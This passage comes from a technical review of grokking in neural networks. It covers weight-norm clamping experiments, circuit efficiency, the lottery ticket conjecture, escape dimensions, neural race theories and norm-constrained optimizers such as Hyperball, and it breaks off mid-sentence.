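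Truong and colleagues found an even narrower range. On addition modulo 59, they varied the training data from 30 to 65 percent of all pairs, and the norm at generalization stayed between 54.8 and 56.4. With stronger weight decay, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the generalization time sevenfold but left the norm at about 49. But this norm rises with the modulus and falls with stronger weight decay.

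These are correlations, and causation could run in either direction. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay alone would cut the norm to 30 to 50 percent of its value in about 700 to 1,200 steps. Their network took more than 8,000 steps to generalize after memorizing the training data. For most of that time, the gradient must have been restoring nearly all the norm that weight decay removed. The norm could fall only as fast as the network learned to fit the data with smaller weights. A falling norm may therefore be a result of better structure rather than its cause.

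### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues built a theory on this connection between norm and structure in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023). A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation, and its efficiency is how large an output it produces for a given weight norm. The network quickly forms a memorizing circuit, which needs more weight for each additional training example it stores. The generalizing circuit takes longer to form and uses the same weights for every example. With enough training data, the generalizing circuit is therefore more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it.

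A small calculation shows why this shift can be complete. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling all of a circuit's weights quadruples its output, so the output is proportional to the squared norm. Suppose that each unit of squared norm adds 0.2 to the right answer's lead over the wrong ones in the generalizing circuit, and 0.1 in the memorizing circuit. A lead of 10 then requires a squared norm of 100 if the memorizing circuit supplies all of it, 75 if each circuit supplies half, and 50 if the generalizing circuit supplies all of it. Shifting any part of the lead to the generalizing circuit lowers the total squared norm, so weight decay favors the shift until the memorizing circuit is gone.

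Researchers often group circuit efficiency with the norm explanations, but it is also a form of the competition version of the selection hypothesis, in which the norm each circuit needs determines which wins. The theory also explains why grokking needs a minimum amount of data. With too few examples, storing them takes a smaller weight norm than computing the answers.

### Norm minimization at zero training loss

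Muşat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proved a more general result about what weight decay does after memorization. The simplest illustration is a two-weight network that multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the results. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, and its weights start at (−1, 1).

Both inputs are 1, so the loss pushes both weights up equally until they reach about (0, 2). The network then gets its one example right, but it gets most other sums wrong because it ignores the first number and doubles the second. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example equally well. Weight decay reduces the squared norm, which is 4 at (0, 2) and 2 at (1, 1), the lowest value among these weights. It therefore moves the weights along the line of perfect fits until they reach (1, 1), where the network can add any two numbers. Halving the strength of weight decay roughly doubles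 the time this takes.

Muşat's theorem extends this picture to networks with many weights. Near the set of weights with zero training loss, the gradient of the loss becomes perpendicular to the set. The loss therefore only keeps the network near the set, while weight decay moves it along the set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. The proof assumes a smooth network with enough weights to memorize the data, squared-error loss, and continuous training with vanishingly weak weight decay. Most grokking experiments instead use cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the network gives to the right answers. This loss never reaches zero with finite weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover those experiments.

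Muşat also simulated modular addition, using these dynamics for the first layer and keeping the second layer optimal for the current first layer. The training loss was zero throughout, yet the network generalized after about 1,000 steps and arranged the numbers in circles. In this setting, norm minimization is enough to produce the delay and the right structure.

### Holding the norm fixed

Clamping the norm tests cause and effect more directly. Truong and colleagues first trained a network on addition modulo 59 without the clamp and recorded its norm when it generalized, about 54.6. They then trained copies from the same starting weights on the same data, but from a fixed step onward they rescaled the weights after every update so that their norm was r times the recorded value. The table gives the median generalization time over 16 seeds.

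| r | Norm held | Steps at learning rate 0.001 | Steps at learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at all four norms, so the norm that free networks reach isn't a threshold. With a limit of 20,000 steps, the slowest setting would have looked as if the high norm had prevented generalization, when it had only delayed it. The times between r = 0.85 and r = 1.15 closely follow a formula that Truong and colleagues call the delay law:

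generalization time ∝ e^(a·r), with a ≈ 7.5

Raising r from 1.00 to 1.15 should therefore multiply the time by e^(7.5 × 0.15), or about 3.1, and the measured times differ by a factor of 3.3. Every increase of about 9 percent in the norm doubles the delay.

The exponent was similar at four moduli from 41 to 71, with separate estimates between 7.1 and 7.9. At modulus 31, a network clamped to 0.85 memorized but didn't generalize in the time allowed, which suggests that the task requires a minimum norm. In a scan of ten norms, the delay followed the exponential up to r = 1.25 and fell below it at 1.30. But Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, repeated the run at 1.25 with more precise arithmetic, and the network still hadn't generalized after 60,000 steps. The original run had taken only about 25,000 because rounding errors sped it up. The good fit at 1.25 is therefore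 misleading, and the flattening at 1.30 may also come from rounding. The formula is reliable only from 0.85 to 1.15.

The norm has to stay at its new value for this to work. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, with r from 0.70 to 1.30, and then let training continue freely, the norm drifted back and the generalization time stayed within about 15 percent of normal. Starting with smaller weights didn't help either, for the same reason.

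The rescaling operation itself isn't the cause of the delay. In the later paper, Truong copied one partly trained network and clamped two of the copies, one at its current norm and one 15 percent higher. Both were rescaled at every step, but the second took 3.4 times as long to grok. The effect is also too large to come from the size of each update relative to the weights. Raising the norm by 15 percent makes relative updates about 13 percent smaller and triples the delay. Raising the learning rate eightfold at the same norms makes updates about eight times larger, but shortens the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

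The norm is harder to separate from weight decay. Truong and colleagues accept that the faster runs at low norms look just like runs with stronger weight decay. They argue that the slow runs at high norms are different, because no amount of weight decay produces those norms. But the comparison covered only decay strengths of 1 and above, and their own free runs with a strength of 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, the same norm as in the runs at r = 1.15. Comparing the times of those two sets of runs would show whether the clamp does anything that weaker decay doesn't.

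Under a clamp, weight decay has almost no effect, because the rescaling immediately restores the norm that decay removes. These networks generalized with a constant norm and effectively no weight decay. This contradicts the simple version of the norm view, in which the delay is the time the norm takes to fall. It is compatible with competition between groups of weights, since under a fixed norm, when one group grows, the others shrink.

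Independent experiments confirm that a low norm speeds up generalization. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 97 with its norm clamped at 45. All ten runs generalized, with a median speedup of 8.6 times over ordinary training. These runs also used an extra loss that gave the model information about the task's structure, but Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, later found that clamping at the best norm produced the same speedup without this loss.

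### What the norm acts through

Larger weights also make a network's output scores larger. The network in the clamp experiments multiplies its input by three layers of weights in turn, so increasing every weight by 15 percent should multiply the scores by about 1.15³, or 1.5. That makes the network much more confident in its answers.

To separate confidence from norm, Truong divided the scores by a fixed number, called the temperature, before calculating the loss. This makes the network less confident without changing any weights. The results for modulus 59 were as follows.

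| r | Temperature | Average size of the scores | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Restoring the scores to their original size removed 83 percent of the extra delay at this modulus and 89 percent at modulus 97, though the norm stayed 15 percent higher. The time to memorize hardly changed. Most of the norm's effect on the delay therefore comes from the size of the scores. With squared error, where the targets fix the size of the scores, raising the norm by 15 percent still lengthened the generalization time by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. Truong doesn't identify the cause of this smaller effect.

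The exact mechanism by which large scores slow generalization isn't clear. A network that assigns nearly all its probability to the correct answer on every training example has a very small gradient. But AdamW divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so even tiny gradients can produce steps of normal size.

The delay law depends on the type of network because the scores matter. LayerNorm rescales the numbers passed between layers to a standard size, so making the earlier weights larger barely changes the output. In a small transformer with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at generalization varied by about 15 percent as they changed the amount of training data. The norm of the last layer, which still sets the size of the scores, varied by only 3 to 5 percent. Clamping any one group of weights changed the delay by at most a factor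 of two. When they removed LayerNorm, the delay law returned with an exponent of about 15, and increasing r from 1.00 to 1.15 raised the median time from 6,608 steps to 73,966.

Only part of the result holds for parity. Networks again generalized at a consistent norm for a given strength of weight decay, and a fourfold change in the learning rate changed that norm by only 3 percent. But the norm shifted with the amount of training data, and clamping it high gave the same delays as weakening weight decay. Truong and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that parity has generalizing solutions at many norms, while modular addition has essentially one.

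### Grokking without a falling norm

Networks can grok while their weight norm rises, so they don't have to shrink their weights in order to generalize. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), a two-layer network groks modular arithmetic without weight decay as its norm increases. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular addition and subtraction, with a final norm larger than the initial one. Golechha (2024) also found grokking with a rising norm on handwritten digits and film reviews, and concluded that the norm is correlated with grokking but doesn't cause it.

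These cases show that grokking does not require a falling norm. The delay law could still hold, because a network whose norm rose might have generalized sooner if its norm had stayed low. The very long delay in Power and colleagues' run without weight decay is consistent with this. A better test of the law would combine a rising norm with a temperature that keeps the scores small.

A deeper problem for the norm view is that the solution with the smallest norm may be wrong. Suppose the rule is that the answer equals the second input, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and answer 2. The weights (0, 1) follow the rule and have a squared norm of 1. The weights (0.4, 0.8) also fit the example and have a squared norm of 0.8, but they fail on other inputs, so minimizing the norm would lead the network away from the rule. A penalty on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, would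 favor the right weights, because it is 1 for the first pair and 1.2 for the second.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau studied larger problems of this kind in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. One was to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a weak L1 penalty, training fit the measurements quickly and recovered the list much later, as in grokking. With ordinary weight decay and large starting weights, the error on the true list dropped suddenly as the norm fell, but training never found the list. They call this "grokking without understanding". The same happened when the solution was a matrix with few independent rows. Recovering that matrix required a third penalty, the nuclear norm, which favors such matrices.

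They also proved that, under certain conditions, the delay for any penalty is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). The delay ends in generalization only if the penalty favors a solution that generalizes. On addition modulo 97, networks grokked with an L1 or nuclear-norm penalty in place of weight decay, and the usual weight norm grew during grokking. So weight decay is only one of the penalties that can produce grokking, and it works on modular addition because the generalizing solution there happens to have a small norm, as circuit efficiency also implies.

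Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest experiment against the norm as the only cause of grokking. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, they disrupted a network's structure while controlling its norm. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the network's internal activity is spread over different directions, and it normally falls before the network generalizes. To slow this fall, they mixed 10 percent of another example's activity into each example's final representation during training. The network then took an average of 19,420 steps to generalize, up from 14,360. When they also rescaled the weights to match the norm of an undisturbed run, the average rose to 22,664.

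Something other than the total norm can therefore delay generalization by thousands of steps. The experiment is weaker evidence that the fall in entropy normally determines when networks generalize, because mixing examples makes the whole task harder. The 22,664 figure also leaves out two of the 30 runs, which never generalized. Entropy also fell in another type of network that did not generalize at all, so the fall isn't enough by itself to produce generalization.

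### Whether norm or structure sets the delay

Truong and colleagues' clamping results are compatible with Minegishi and colleagues' work on grokked tickets, though the two seem to conflict. Clamping the norm changes the delay before generalization without supplying any structure, while a grokked ticket generalizes much sooner than a full network with the same starting norm. But Minegishi and colleagues matched the norm only at the start, and a one-time change in norm has little effect, so their control would have come out the same way even if the norm during training were very important. Truong and colleagues clamped only full networks, so their results can't show how much a good mask would help at a given norm.

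The findings could be reconciled if the norm affects when a network generalizes and structure determines what it learns. A network's weights have an overall size, the norm, and a direction, the proportions between them. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) combined the direction of one partly trained network with the norm of another, then continued training. In all 40 cases, the final network used frequencies closer to those of the network that supplied the direction. A random direction equally far from the original had no such effect, so the direction carried specific information about the solution.

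The norm had a weaker effect. On average, it moved the new network's delay about 30 percent of the way toward the delay of the network the norm was taken from. The norm was changed only once, and one-time changes had little effect in earlier experiments. The result is good evidence that the norm doesn't determine which solution the network learns, but it isn't a fair measure of how much the norm affects timing.

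However, the division between timing and content is too neat, because structure also affects timing. Jeong and colleagues nearly eliminated the delay by restricting the network to the right subspace. Howe provided structure more gently, with an extra loss that pulls together the network's internal representations of pairs with the same answer and pushes the others apart. This loss also raised the norm from around 50 to between 105 and 150, yet 22 of 30 runs with the loss and no clamp generalized within 50,000 epochs. When Howe made ordinary training follow exactly the same norms, none of 15 runs did.

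The effect of the extra loss depended on how it grouped pairs. None of 20 runs generalized when it grouped them at random, but 14 of 15 did when it grouped them by a − b, the wrong rule that needs the same waves. Those runs usually generalized no sooner than with ordinary training. The random grouping kept the output scores as moderate as the correct one did, so moderate scores aren't enough for generalization. But it also pushed the network toward features that are useful only for memorizing, so its failure doesn't show what would happen with moderate scores and no misleading structure.

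The most informative result comes from Howe's second paper, which clamped the norm at values from 35 to 70. Raising the norm by 10 made generalization at least 31 times slower in ordinary training, but only 1.22 times slower with the extra loss. The norm therefore has little effect when the network is given the structure it would otherwise have to find by itself.

Competition between circuits could explain why. In the earlier two-circuit example, if the memorizing circuit holds nearly all of a fixed squared norm of 50, the right answer leads by 5, and with 58 wrong answers the network gives it a probability of about 72 percent. Moving 1 percent of the squared norm to the generalizing circuit raises the lead by 0.05 and lowers the loss by about 0.014. If the norm is 15 percent larger, the squared norm is about 66, the lead is 6.6, and the probability is 93 percent. Moving 1 percent of the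 squared norm then lowers the loss by only 0.005, so the generalizing circuit's advantage is about a third of what it was.

The match with the measured threefold delay is partly luck, because I chose the efficiencies for convenience and AdamW complicates the link between gradient and speed. But the calculation shows how a high norm could slow selection without changing which subnetwork is eventually selected. It would also explain why the norm matters less when a mask has already removed the memorizing circuit.

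### Crossing masks with norms

Combining the two interventions would settle the question directly. Researchers would take a grokked mask and a random mask that keeps the same number of weights in each layer, reset both subnetworks to their original starting weights, and train each with its norm clamped either low or high. No published experiment appears to have done this. The table gives the generalization times that three views predict.

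| Mask and norm | Only the norm matters | Only the mask matters | A high norm slows the search for structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokked mask, low norm | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Grokked mask, high norm | Slow | Fast | Fast |
| Random mask, low norm | Fast | Slow | Moderate |
| Random mask, high norm | Slow | Slow | Very slow |

A fourth possibility is that both matter but don't interact. If so, raising r from 0.85 to 1.15, which made the full network about nine times slower, should slow both subnetworks by the same factor. The competition version of the selection hypothesis fits the last column of the table best, because the grokked mask should remove most of the memorizing subnetwork that a high norm would otherwise preserve. The clamp can't help test the pre-existing version's prediction about accuracy before training, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases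 by the same positive number doesn't change which answer scores highest.

A subnetwork with 40 percent of the weights may naturally generalize at a different norm from the full network, so the same clamp could be high for one and low for the other. Each subnetwork's clamp would need to be set relative to the norm at which it generalizes in an unclamped run, but a random mask that never generalizes wouldn't have such a norm. A useful second comparison would adjust the temperature so that all the subnetworks have output scores of similar size, since the scores account for most of the norm's effect.

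Howe's scan is the closest existing experiment, and it favors the last column. Supplying structure nearly removed the effect of the norm instead of speeding up every run by the same factor. But the scan used only three seeds at each norm, and the extra loss also limits the output scores, which a mask might not do. The pattern reversed below a norm of about 35 to 40, where ordinary training generalized within hundreds of epochs and runs with the extra loss stalled. Howe also didn't repeat the scan with the random grouping, so the results can't separate the effect of good structure from that of having an extra loss.

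## Why a good subnetwork may not be enough

Retraining a grokked ticket shows what a subnetwork can learn by itself. In ordinary training, the same subnetwork learns alongside all the weights that the mask would have removed, and those weights can change what it learns. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) argue that this interaction undermines the lottery ticket conjecture, the popular idea that large networks are easier to train because they contain more potential winning tickets. They collected 40 passages from papers, blog posts and lecture slides that suggest or reinforce this idea, including one from Nanda and colleagues' paper on grokking.

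According to Martinelli and colleagues, comparing training to a lottery implies three properties:

- Sufficiency: if the full network contains a winning ticket at the start, training will succeed.
- Scaling: the chance of success rises with the number of subnetworks, which grows extremely fast as the network gets wider.
- Independence: how one subnetwork turns out doesn't depend on the rest of the network.

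If all three held, training a large network would amount to training many small ones side by side and keeping one that worked.

### Adding neurons to a winning ticket

To test whether a good subnetwork is enough, Martinelli and colleagues generated data from a "teacher" network with two inputs and four hidden ReLU neurons, then trained other four-neuron networks to reproduce its outputs. A perfect solution exists, so a run either reaches a loss of practically zero or gets stuck. Seven of 100 random starts succeeded, and these became the winning tickets. They then added one neuron to each ticket, using 30 different sets of random weights for the new neuron, and trained the five-neuron networks. Only about 65 percent succeeded. They followed the gradient with a high-precision solver rather than ordinary training steps, so large or noisy steps can't explain the failures.

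An extra neuron can interfere because all the neurons learn from the same error. Suppose the right output for some input is 1 and the ticket alone gives 0.4. Training the ticket alone would push its output up. But if the extra neuron adds 0.9, the total is 1.3, and training pushes the ticket's output down instead. The larger network succeeds only if the ticket reaches the solution and the extra neuron stops interfering.

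Pruning experiments make this second requirement easy to miss, because magnitude pruning finds tickets in networks where the other weights have already become small and fairly harmless. Martinelli and colleagues use this to explain how the lottery ticket hypothesis can be true while the conjecture is false. They accept that winning tickets exist but suggest "trainable subnetworks hypothesis" as a more neutral name.

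The experiment shows that a good subnetwork does not guarantee success, but it still seems to help a lot. Only 7 percent of random four-neuron networks succeeded. A five-neuron network contains five four-neuron subnetworks, and even if each had an independent 7 percent chance, only about 30 percent of the larger networks would succeed. The 65 percent figure is more than twice that.

For the second test, Martinelli and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and an image network with six convolutional layers that Frankle and Carbin had also studied. They found winning tickets by repeated pruning, then restored half of the removed connections, chosen at random. They set the restored weights so that the ticket's first gradient pointed as nearly as possible opposite to the gradient it would have had alone, and then trained the network normally. These networks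 were less accurate than the tickets alone at nearly every level of pruning. Only the most heavily pruned tickets improved, perhaps because they had been too small.

However, when the restored weights were random, the networks did as well as the tickets alone or better. Martinelli and colleagues reply, correctly, that one counterexample refutes a general rule. But ordinary training starts from random weights, not from weights chosen to do harm, so the test with random weights is closer to what the conjecture describes. Its result isn't strong support for the conjecture either, since the extra weights may have improved accuracy without help from the ticket.

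The harmful version was also a large disturbance. For a ticket with 13 percent of the original weights, restoring half of the removed weights adds more than three times as many weights as the ticket has. The search for harmful weights could also increase their norm, and large weights might disrupt a ticket regardless of their direction. Random weights scaled to the same norm would be a useful control.

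### Counting subnetworks

The scaling argument is easy to state as a formula. Suppose that a task needs four hidden neurons and that a four-neuron network fails with probability p. A network with m hidden neurons contains

N = m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3)/24

four-neuron subnetworks. If one good subnetwork were sufficient and their outcomes were independent, the full network would fail only when all N of them failed, so its failure rate would be at most p^N.

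The table shows what this predicts if p is 80 percent, a value chosen only for illustration. It also shows two estimates by Martinelli and colleagues that are more modest. One treats each neuron as an independent draw and requires at least four good ones. The other counts only subnetworks that share no neurons, so five neurons count as 1.25 subnetworks.

| Hidden neurons | Four-neuron subnetworks | Failure rate, independent subnetworks | Failure rate, independent neurons | Failure rate, no shared neurons |
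|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 33% | 53% | 76% |
| 6 | 15 | 3.5% | 32% | 72% |

The predicted failure rate is far lower when counting sets of connections instead of sets of neurons. A five-neuron network with two inputs and one output has 455 subnetworks of the right size, and its predicted failure rate is about 1 in 10^44.

Martinelli and colleagues measured the actual failure rate with a different four-neuron teacher, training 4,000 networks at each width from four to seven. Wider networks failed less often, but the rate fell much more slowly than either way of counting subnetworks predicted. The measured rate lay between the two modest estimates.

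Independence fails partly because subnetworks overlap. In a five-neuron network, any two four-neuron subnetworks share three neurons, so if one is bad, the other probably is too. This overlap alone can make the prediction badly wrong, even where sufficiency holds. For example, *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) uses the lottery idea to explain why wide networks do better on a task with four clusters of points. Four neurons are enough for this task, but a good start needs at least one neuron in each of four quadrants. If each neuron lands in a random quadrant, four neurons cover all the quadrants 9 percent of the time, and ten neurons do so 78 percent of the time. Ten neurons contain 210 four-neuron subnetworks, and treating these as independent would put the failure rate at about one in a billion, when it is actually 22 percent.

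More random draws help in this example, but each draw is a neuron, not a subnetwork. The slow decline that Martinelli and colleagues measured therefore doesn't by itself refute the claim that a good subnetwork is enough, since strongly correlated subnetworks would also produce the same decline. The evidence against that claim comes from adding neurons to winning tickets.

### Escape dimensions

Martinelli and colleagues themselves explain the success of wide networks using the loss landscape, which assigns a loss to every setting of the weights. Training moves downhill and can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss. At a saddle, the gradient is also zero, but the loss falls in at least one direction. Extra neurons turn local minima into saddles by adding directions in which the loss falls, which Martinelli and colleagues call escape dimensions.

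The argument relies on a result that Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000. If a small network is at a local minimum, we can replace one of its hidden neurons with two copies that have the same input weights as the original and output weights that add up to the original one. An output weight of 2, for example, can become 1 and 1. The larger network computes the same function, and its gradient is still zero.

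But the two copies can now move apart. Suppose the original neuron contributes aσ(wx) to the output, where x is the input, w the input weight, a the output weight and σ a smooth nonlinear function. Give each copy half of a, then raise one input weight by a small amount ε and lower the other by ε. To a close approximation, their combined contribution is

aσ(wx) + (a/2)ε²x²σ″(wx)

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. The changes proportional to ε cancel, which is why the gradient doesn't reveal this direction. The remaining term changes the output in a way that was not available to the single neuron by a small shift in w. If it reduces the error, the loss falls.

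If the extra term increases the error, splitting the output weight differently can reverse the term's sign. With output weights of 2a and −a, raising the input weights by ε and 2ε respectively gives an extra term of −aε²x²σ″(wx). Because the output weight can be split in different proportions, the small network's minimum becomes a line of points in the larger network, and whether training can escape depends on where along the line it arrives.

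Martinelli and colleagues illustrate this by training a three-neuron network on data from a four-neuron teacher. The network gets stuck at a mean squared error of about 0.0001. They then return to the same starting weights, split the third neuron into two almost identical copies, and train again. The four-neuron network follows nearly the same path and slows down at about the same loss. The tiny difference between the copies then grows until they take on different roles, and the network matches the teacher exactly.

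This is a problem for the idea of lucky starting weights, because the fourth neuron began as a copy of the third and so added no better weights. The example makes the escape look easy, though, since three neurons could never have matched the teacher. In a harder case, Martinelli and colleagues took a four-neuron network stuck at a poor minimum and split one neuron to make five. The larger network escaped but settled in another minimum that was not the best possible.

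Escape can also be very slow. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) reports that training often ends up in long channels close to these lines of saddles. Along a channel, the input weights of two neurons become equal while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss decreases so slowly that the network appears to have reached an ordinary minimum.

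A second part of the argument is that good solutions come to outnumber saddles as the network widens. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) derives formulas for how many flat regions of each kind neuron duplication and similar symmetries create. For a task that needs four neurons, the formulas give 51 regions of saddles and 24 of perfect solutions at width four, 181 and 360 at width five, and 603 and 3,720 at width six.

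These counts don't give the probability of success, which depends on how much of the space of starting weights leads to each region. They also leave out any minima that symmetry doesn't create. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their theory explains why extra width should help, but it doesn't predict the failure rates they measured, so it has not passed the quantitative test that the lottery argument failed.

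### Races between neurons and pathways

In another group of theories, parts of a network still compete, but they are not independent subnetworks. In neural race accounts, these parts learn at different speeds, and the fastest reduces the error before the others have learned much. The slower parts then receive smaller gradients and stay small.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyzed this in networks with gates that switch pathways on and off for each input. One task had ten types of input and ten types of output, giving 100 routes. A network could learn a separate pathway for each route or send all the routes through one shared pathway. Both would fit the training data, but the shared hidden weights learn faster because they get training signals from every route in the training data. The shared pathway therefore comes to dominate, and because it treats every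 type of input alike, the network also handles routes absent from training.

This form of selection affects generalization, but only under certain conditions. The shared pathway reliably dominated only when training included about 40 percent of the routes. The starting weights also had to be small, since networks with large ones still reached zero training error but failed on new routes. Saxe and colleagues also specified in advance which gates would open for each input, whereas an ordinary network has to learn this.

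*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) applies the idea to the lottery ticket conjecture, with individual ReLU neurons as the competitors. The network has one hidden layer and sorts inputs into two classes. The argument has three steps.

1. Alignment. Each neuron's incoming weights rotate toward a target direction, which early in training is roughly the difference between the summed inputs of the two classes. Only inputs that activate the neuron count.
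2. Unlocking. A neuron barely grows while its weights are nearly perpendicular to the target, and grows faster as they turn toward it.
3. Racing. The neurons that align first grow exponentially and reduce the error, which slows the growth of all the neurons that share their target.

The growth equation for the second and third steps is

da/dt = λ g cos(δ) a

Here a is the size of the neuron's incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weights, λ is the learning rate, g is the strength of the signal from the data, and δ is the angle between the incoming weights and the target. As the error falls, g falls for the whole group.

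Suppose λg is 0.01 per step and two neurons start at a = 0.0001 with constant cosines of 0.9 and 0.6. After 1,000 steps, the better-aligned neuron has reached 0.81 and the other only 0.04, a ratio of 20. If both had started at 0.1, the better-aligned neuron would have reached 0.8 after about 230 steps, when the other would already be at 0.4. Neurons that start with small weights take longer to grow, so a slight advantage in alignment has time to become a large difference in size.

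Tiny initial weights make the neurons nearly independent for a while. The network gives both classes almost equal probability whatever any one neuron does, so the error depends on the data and hardly at all on the other neurons. A neuron's early growth can therefore be predicted from its own weights. The norm-share equation can count as evidence for selection only with this kind of prediction. Martinelli and colleagues' results don't conflict with Pinson's, because their extra neurons came from a standard initialization with larger weights and could change the error from the first step.

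Pinson tested the theory with 250 neurons and 200 grayscale CIFAR-10 images, with airplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. With very small starting weights, initial alignment mostly predicted which neurons would end up with the largest weights. Alignment at step 500, before the loss had dropped, predicted this very well. With more typical starting weights, the initial plateau in the loss disappeared and the exponential pattern became less clear, though early alignment still correlated with final size. With 2,000 images, the pattern was weaker still.

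The theory also assumes that each neuron keeps responding to the same inputs during the race. Once the loss begins to fall, both those inputs and the target directions can change, which lets some neurons catch up. Groups with a weaker signal start their races later, so pruning too early could remove neurons that the network needs. Martinelli and colleagues add that Pinson's tickets are single neurons, whereas Frankle and Carbin's were subnetworks, and that the lottery comparison would need a new definition to account for this difference.

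Races and saddles can be parts of the same process. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) describes training from very small weights as a series of plateaus and drops. On a plateau, the network is near a saddle. Some neurons are active and have reduced the error as far as they can, while the rest are dormant, with weights close to zero. The dormant neurons barely affect one another, and each grows according to how well its output matches the remaining error. The first to become large makes the loss drop. All the active neurons then adjust together, each affecting the others, until the next plateau.

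Kunin and colleagues also applied this to modular addition, using a two-layer network with squaring. The network learns one frequency at a time, starting with the strongest one in the numerical code for the inputs. The minimum wait before it learns a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength, so a frequency half as strong has a minimum wait eight times as long. When the inputs are unrelated symbols, every frequency is equally strong, so the starting weights determine the choice of frequency, as in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Kunin and colleagues trained on the full addition table, so their plateaus are periods of high training loss, unlike the plateau in grokking.

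### The same test applied to grokking

Martinelli and colleagues studied whether training reaches a low loss, and they explicitly set generalization aside. Their five-neuron networks were far too small to memorize 30,000 training examples, so a network that fit the data had also learned the teacher's function. A network that groks has to move from one good fit to another, as in Muşat's account of weight decay, rather than escape a minimum with a high training loss. Extra dimensions may help explain why larger networks memorize sooner, but they don't explain why generalization comes so much later.

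The competition version of the selection hypothesis does not assume that subnetworks are independent, because one can displace another only if they affect each other, for instance by reducing the error that both learn from. An extra neuron that makes a winning ticket fail is an example of this interference. The objection is stronger against the pre-existing and trainable versions if they assume that a good subnetwork at the start guarantees success. It does not apply if they are limited to the claim that a good subnetwork makes success more likely.

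If the candidates in the competition version are not independent, however, researchers may have to predict the winner from the state of the whole network instead of examining each candidate separately.

Minegishi and colleagues' grokking experiments show that containing a good subnetwork is not enough for a network to generalize promptly, although they didn't present the experiments as a test of this. Their full network contains the grokked ticket, with the same starting weights, yet it generalizes only after a long delay.

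This result fits the competition version, in which the other weights support memorization and hold back the generalizing subnetwork, but it could also reflect the information stored in the mask. Restoring the removed weights in stages would help distinguish these explanations. If competition causes the delay, the delay should return gradually as the restored weights become able to memorize the training pairs, and restoring weights that can't memorize should have little effect. Light pruning helped less in Minegishi and colleagues' results, which suggests competition, but it also leaves a larger starting norm, so the restoration experiment would need a norm clamp.

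## How norm constraints stabilize training

Researchers fix the norm in grokking experiments to test what causes the delay, while engineers use norm constraints as a tool for training large models. Engineers explain the benefits without mentioning subnetworks. They say a constraint keeps each update in proportion to the weights it changes, limits how far the output can move when the inputs or weights change, and stops the numbers inside the network from growing out of control. Subnetwork selection is needed only to explain evidence that these mechanisms don't.

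### Three kinds of constraint

Most norm constraints apply to one weight matrix at a time. A matrix W stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. The Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, is the weight norm of a single matrix and equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. The spectral norm, ‖W‖₂, is the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has a Frobenius norm of 5 and a spectral norm of 4.

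Hyperball, which Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, holds the Frobenius norm of each matrix at its initial value R and also fixes the size of each update. Let u be the update from an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW, let η be the learning rate, and let Normalize divide a matrix by its Frobenius norm. The rule is

W ← R · Normalize(W − ηR · Normalize(u))

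The earlier weights (2, −3, 6) have a norm of 7. If an update would move them by (2, −1, 1) and η = 0.1, Hyperball shortens the move to a length of 0.7, which gives about (2.57, −3.29, 6.29). It then rescales the result to (2.39, −3.05, 5.83) to restore the norm to 7. An update ten times as large in the same direction would produce the same weights. The norm clamp in the grokking experiments fixed only the norm of the weights, so a large update could still change their direction a lot.

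Spectral constraints limit the largest singular value instead. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) compares several versions. A spectral cap replaces each singular value σ with min(σ_max, σ), while spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix until its largest singular value is at most σ_max. With σ_max = 3.5, a cap turns singular values of 3 and 4 into 3 and 3.5, and normalization turns them into about 2.6 and 3.5.

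The Spectral Sphere Optimizer, from *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* by Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), holds the largest singular value at a radius R that depends on the layer's dimensions. At each step it looks for the update direction Φ that solves

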